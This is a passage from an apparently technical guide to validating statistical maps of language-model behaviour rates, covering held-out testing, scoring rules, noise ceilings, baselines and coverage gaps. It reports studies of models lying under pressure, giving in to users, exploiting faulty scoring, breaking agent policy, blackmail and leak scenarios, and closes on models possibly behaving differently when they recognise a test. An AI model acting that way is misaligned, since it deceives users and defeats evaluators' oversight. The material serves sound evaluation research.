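A search that succeeds in finding failures can still leave imprecise estimates for most of the input space. Suppose the medical evaluator divides the space into 20 regions, starts with five runs in each, and spends the other 300 on the two that look worst. For failure rates near one half, the standard error is 0.04 in those two regions and 0.22 in the other 18. An even split would have given 0.11 everywhere. The imprecision matters when the questions change, for example if a regulator sets a stricter threshold, or if an update moves the failures to a region that had only five runs before the update.

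Huang and colleagues report this kind of narrowing. The failures their rule chose from the fixed pool were less varied than a random selection, with an embedding diversity of about 0.7 compared with 1.0. When a language model wrote new questions on chosen topics, diversity returned to between 0.94 and 1.0. But they measured the number and variety of failures, not whether the emulator predicted behaviour well elsewhere. Neither Clotho nor Generative Active Testing was designed to map behaviour rates, and Long's comparison with a known surface was synthetic. The evidence that adaptive designs produce better maps therefore comes mostly from simulators, such as those Binois and colleagues tested.

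For a first map, a cautious evaluator could use 200 of the 400 runs for a space-filling design, 80 for random prompts, and 120 for prompts chosen by a score. The map score suits those 120 runs if nobody has decided which failures matter. If the developer has a limit in mind, such as a failure rate of 0.3 in emergencies, the boundary score is better, with a cap on the runs for any one prompt.

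## How can one tell whether a map is right?

An emulator always returns a complete map, whether or not its predictions are any good. To find out, the evaluator has to run prompts that played no part in the fit and compare the results with the predictions. Suppose the medical evaluator gets a second budget of 400 runs for this. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Draw 40 points at random from the input space, ignoring the design, and ask someone who hasn't seen the results to write a prompt for each.
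2. Record the map's prediction and 95% interval for every prompt before running any of them.
3. Run each prompt ten times.
4. Compare the predictions with the observed rates.

The evaluator can use these prompts for a fair test only once, because adjusting the length-scale after seeing the results and then scoring the new map on the same prompts will give too favourable a score. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour rates in nine evaluations, covering behaviours such as lying under pressure and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. They chose their settings on one part of the data and scored the rest once. In the first part, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models' mainly in two evaluations. In the rest of the data, the advantage in those two, measured as a difference in correlation,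 was −0.11 and +0.03.

An evaluator without a second budget can use *cross-validation*, which means leaving out some of the mapped prompts, fitting the emulator to the rest, predicting the missing ones, and repeating until every prompt has been left out. Prompts with the same or nearly the same coordinates should be left out together. If the chest-pain prompt stays in while the evaluator predicts the left-arm prompt, the emulator can score well by copying the chest-pain result. The score also covers only the prompts in the design, so after an adaptive search it mostly reflects the regions where the search ended up.

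### Scoring the predictions

The mean squared error is the average of $(\hat p_i - \mu_i)^2$, where $\hat p_i$ is the observed rate for held-out prompt $i$ and $\mu_i$ is the map's prediction. It is easy to interpret but increases very little when a map is wrong about rare failures. Suppose a prompt fails in 2 of 20 runs, and one map predicts a failure rate of 0.05 while another predicts 0.001. Their squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.0098, which both look small.

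The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability the map gave the observed count. The second map gave two failures in 20 runs a probability about a thousand times lower than the first map did, so its log score is 6.9 lower. If a map gives a range of plausible rates, the evaluator averages the probability over that range before taking the logarithm.

Interval coverage tests the map's stated uncertainty. For an observed rate, wording and sampling noise add to the uncertainty about the surface, so the variance is approximately

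$$s^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{r}$$

If a map predicts a rate of 0.70 with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.10, and the wording variance is 0.0064, the 95% interval for the rate observed over ten runs is 0.70 ± 0.38. An observed rate of 0.40 would not count against the map. With 100 runs, the interval would narrow to 0.70 ± 0.27, and 0.40 would fall outside it.

About 38 of the 40 observed rates should fall inside their intervals. If the intervals were right, five or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time. The evaluator should also count misses by region, because intervals can have the right coverage on average and still be too narrow in some regions.

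### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect map can't predict noisy observed rates exactly. The best score that such a map could get is the *noise ceiling*. In the running example, the surface has a variance of 0.067, wording adds 0.006, and sampling adds 0.177 divided by the number of runs. An emulator that had found the true surface would still score as follows:

| Runs per held-out prompt | Squared error of the true surface | Squared error of a constant | Highest expected correlation |
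|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.183 | 0.250 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.091 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.93 |
| Unlimited | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.5 between predictions and single runs might look poor, but here it would be close to perfect.

The evaluator can subtract the sampling variance from the squared error, using the same term as in Wang's correction:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[(\hat p_i-\mu_i)^2 - \frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{r-1}\right]$$

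Suppose the 40 prompts give a squared error of 0.034, and the second term, which comes from sampling, averages 0.018. The corrected error is 0.016, so the map typically misses a prompt's true rate by 0.13, rather than the 0.18 implied by the uncorrected error. If comparing several texts at the same coordinates shows that wording accounts for 0.006 of the corrected error, the remaining 0.010 is error in the surface itself, which is then typically off by 0.10. With only 40 prompts, the corrected error has a standard error of about 0.008. Comparing two maps on the same runs requires no correction, because the sampling term is the same for both.

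To estimate their ceilings, Blandfort and Pawar simulated pairs of new results from each observed rate and its number of runs, then measured how well the pairs correlated. They took the square root of this correlation because both simulated sets contain noise, whereas a perfect prediction contains none. They excluded results for which the correlation between pairs was below 0.5. This method can overestimate the ceiling because it treats noise in the observed rates as real variation. Even if all the true rates were equal, two simulated sets of the original size would have a correlation of about 0.5, so the cutoff might let through some results that are pure noise.

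### What a map has to beat

A map is worth its cost only if it predicts better than much simpler methods. Here are some for the running example, with sampling noise in the held-out rates already subtracted:

| Prediction | Corrected squared error |
|---|---|
| A constant, the overall average | 0.073 |
| The observed rate of the nearest of 40 tested prompts, with ten runs each | about 0.032 |
| The average rate at the prompt's severity, ignoring reluctance | 0.021 |
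| The evaluator's map | 0.016 |
| The true surface | 0.006 |

The map is far better than a constant, but only slightly better than a rule that ignores reluctance. Reporting only the first comparison would overstate how much the map shows about reluctant users. The nearest-prompt method does worse than the severity rule mainly because it copies one prompt's noise and wording.

It is often hard to predict a system's behaviour more accurately than a regression on prompt category does. *RPRA* (2026) describes giving small language models a "report card" with their most common score on each dataset. This helped them predict how another model would judge their answers, although the report card contained no information about individual questions.

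Other models' results can be a strong baseline too. Blandfort and Pawar predicted each model's behaviour rates by averaging the other models' rates under the same conditions. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.53 with the measured rates, and 0.89 for exploiting a faulty scoring scheme. Showing a model the exact test questions and asking what it would do gave a correlation of only 0.24. But when the behaviour was an airline booking agent breaking company policy, the correlation between other models' rates and the measured rates was −0.09. An emulator that only reproduces what assistants have in common could therefore score well on some behaviours and miss what is distinctive about the system under test.

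A system's stated confidence is easy to collect but unreliable. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, describe it as an inconsistent and overoptimistic predictor of correct answers. In their tests of 12 models on 38 tasks, ratings of the effort a task required were less overoptimistic.

### Leaving out whole regions

A randomly chosen held-out prompt usually has a tested prompt nearby, so it mainly tests whether the emulator can fill small gaps. To test larger gaps, the evaluator can remove every prompt with both severity and reluctance above 0.7, refit the emulator, and predict the missing results. With a length-scale of 0.2, a reluctant emergency at the corner then has a correlation of at most 0.32 with any remaining prompt. A Gaussian process should give it a wide interval, and the evaluator can check whether that interval contains the observed rate. A regression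 with no joint effect of severity and reluctance would probably predict too high a rate, with a narrow interval that excludes the observed one.

The evaluator should repeat this for several regions, and for whole categories such as a language or a type of complaint. The error on these tests better indicates how well the map will perform on kinds of prompt that nobody thought to include.

### How predictable are language models?

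The largest studies predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. They usually score these predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Randomness in the outcomes also limits how high the AUROC can go. If prompts' true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each prompt were run once, predicting every rate exactly would score only 0.83. With the distribution that Wang fitted to models' accuracy on individual questions, and an average accuracy of one half, the ceiling would be about 0.91.

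In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the results of 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They combined four ways of turning text into numbers with three standard classifiers, which gave 492 pairs of model and predictor. Most pairs did only slightly better or worse than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7.

They also measured how useful the predictions would be for deciding which questions to let a model answer. A predictor rejects the questions that look riskiest until the model's error rate on the rest is low enough. Some pairs could keep a good share of the questions when the limit was a 20% error rate. The share fell sharply at 10%, and with limits below 5% it was close to zero for every pair. The medical developer would face the same problem using the map to decide which messages to pass to a nurse.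 Results were worse when the predictors, trained on MMLU-Pro, had to predict performance on a different benchmark.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports better results from rated features. It covers 15 models and 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. The predictors used either 18 ratings of what each question demands plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, the question's text, or averaged word embeddings. These are the AUROCs, averaged over models with more weight on the more accurate ones:

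| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated features | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model fine-tuned on the text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The three methods gave similar results on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing, while the ratings still had some predictive value. The probabilities based on ratings were also off by only about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the other methods. The ratings' decline was uneven across models: their score fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. The preprint attributes the decline mainly to combinations of demands that the training questions did not cover. This explanation is plausible and supports using space-filling designs, but the study did not test it.

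The two studies' results on familiar material differ partly because their prediction tasks differ. *PredictaBoard* tests how well one can predict which questions within one benchmark a model will get wrong, whereas the other study mixes benchmarks of very different difficulty. GPT-4o answered 27% of the questions correctly on a chemistry benchmark and 99% on one about date arithmetic. In an equal mixture of the two, a predictor that knew only which benchmark each question came from would have an AUROC of 0.88. The mixed study's stated baseline is a constant, with an AUROC of 0.5, but each benchmark's average would be a much tougher comparison. The results on new benchmarks are therefore more impressive, because no such average is available for them.

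Headline figures also need checking. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about this research, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting performance on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The preprint's AUROC for GPT-4o is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones, so the article may be presenting an AUROC as an accuracy. If 88% is an accuracy, the baseline is 71% rather than 50%, because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time.

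Researchers have less evidence on how well they can predict tendencies, which are closer than abilities to what a behaviour map describes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* treats success as most likely when a tendency falls within an ideal band. For example, a model choosing between gambles can do badly by being either reckless or too cautious. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and predictions improved when the researchers combined tendencies with abilities. But they had pushed the models towards extremes and written easy questions so that ability would matter little. Ordinary differences between prompts may be harder to predict.

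### Failures that a good score can hide

Suppose a group of prompts that reliably cause failures makes up 1% of the input distribution. The chance that 100 independent random prompts all miss it is

$$0.99^{100} = 0.37$$

If a kind of prompt makes up 1% of inputs, it takes 299 random prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one, the same number needed to rule out a 1% failure rate. With 40 random held-out prompts, the chance of including none is 67%.

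Where the system's behaviour jumps between tested prompts, as in the earlier example of the assistant's advice, a smooth emulator can give a wrong prediction with a small standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on how near the tested prompts are, not on what the system does between them.

Including a few prompts from the group might not change the verdict either. An error of 0.5 throughout 1% of the input distribution adds only 0.0025 to the map's expected squared error, less than a third of the standard error from 40 prompts. Someone who cares about rare, severe failures therefore needs to search for them separately, even if the map's average score is good.

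A space-filling design rules out large untested gaps. On a 20 by 20 grid, with a prompt in the middle of each cell, every circle with a radius above 0.035 contains a tested prompt. With 40 prompts, that radius is at least about 0.1, so a circular region covering 3% of the map could go untested. With six coordinates, even a grid of 729 prompts leaves points 0.41 from the nearest prompt. A long, thin region can lie entirely between the prompts, whatever its area.

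These guarantees also apply only to the chosen coordinates. Suppose the assistant fails whenever a user mentions a particular medicine, and one message in 200 does so. The failures would be scattered across all levels of severity and reluctance, so no part of the map would look unusual. A space-filling design could cover both coordinates closely without including any prompt that mentions the medicine.

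### From the map to real use

To predict the average rate in use, the evaluator weights each prediction $\mu(x)$ by the share of messages $q(x)$ at that point:

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\mu(x)$$

Suppose that in the running example 70% of messages describe trivial symptoms, 25% moderate ones and 5% emergencies, and that at every severity 80% of users are willing to see a doctor, 15% are somewhat reluctant and 5% flatly refuse. Across the nine points in the first table, the unweighted average rate of recommending a doctor is 0.47, but the average weighted by these frequencies is 0.30. In 100,000 messages there would be about 250 emergencies from users who flatly refuse, and the assistant would fail to recommend a doctor in about 125 of them.

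Reweighting also reduces precision, because a few common kinds of message dominate the result. If the evaluator spread 400 runs equally over the nine points and weighted the observed rates, the average would be about as precise as one from 120 equally weighted runs. The validation score needs the same weights, since a map with a good unweighted score could still be poor for the messages that users send most.

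Some messages will fall outside the map, perhaps because they contain a photograph, ask about someone else's child, or are in a language that the evaluator didn't test. If 15% of messages fall outside it and the average rate is 0.30 for the rest, the overall rate could be from 0.26 to 0.41. The evaluator should report the share of messages outside the map instead of letting the emulator extrapolate. Messages with familiar content can also differ in form. Typos did harm in the tests by Romanou and colleagues, so a map made from clean text may be too optimistic about hurried users.

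New test prompts that fit the same description may not produce the same pattern of behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write new scenarios from descriptions of their test conditions, then measured how the models behaved in them. The rates in the new scenarios had an average correlation of 0.14 with those in the original tests. Showing the original questions to the language model that wrote the scenarios did not help. The correlation was 0.56 for one set of scenarios, about agents that might blackmail people or leak information, so some behaviour carries over. Still, the overall result suggests that evaluators should validate a map on prompts from a different source, preferably real messages.

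Long conversations are harder to map because each reply depends on everything before it. If an assistant had an independent 1% chance of failing at each turn, it would fail at least once in 18% of 20-turn conversations. A map of only opening messages can't show whether failures are independent or whether a user's persistence makes them more likely.

Agents add actions and their results to this history. In the airline test, an agent could take up to 40 steps while a simulated customer kept demanding something the policy forbade. When models were shown only the opening situation, their predictions of their own violation rates had an average correlation of 0.11 with the actual rates. This figure is rough because the test had only seven held-out conditions. An evaluator could treat the state of the conversation as an input, with coordinates such as the number of refusals so far, but each run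 would cost far more.

A map also describes one version of a system under one group of settings. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour. Settings can change behaviour too, as when Claude Sonnet 5 answered one type of question about its past behaviour with reasoning on but refused it with reasoning off. The medical evaluator could rerun the 40 held-out prompts ten times each after every update. A uniform change of 0.10 in the behaviour rate would be more than three standard errors, but the rerun could easily miss a change confined to a small region.

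Validation is hardest when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in 480 runs of scenarios about blackmail, leaks and similar harms, at either of two reasoning settings. If the model would behave the same way in real use, 480 clean runs would put its average failure rate in such scenarios below 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge they can't tell whether such results reflect how a model is disposed to act or its recognition of the test. Held-out prompts from the same source don't help, because they look just as much like tests.

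For the medical assistant, the evaluator can compare test prompts with real messages that have the same coordinates, including how the messages were presented to the system. A consistent difference in behaviour rates would be a warning that the map may be wrong, though differences in wording could also cause it. For blackmail and other rare harms, there may be no real cases to compare.
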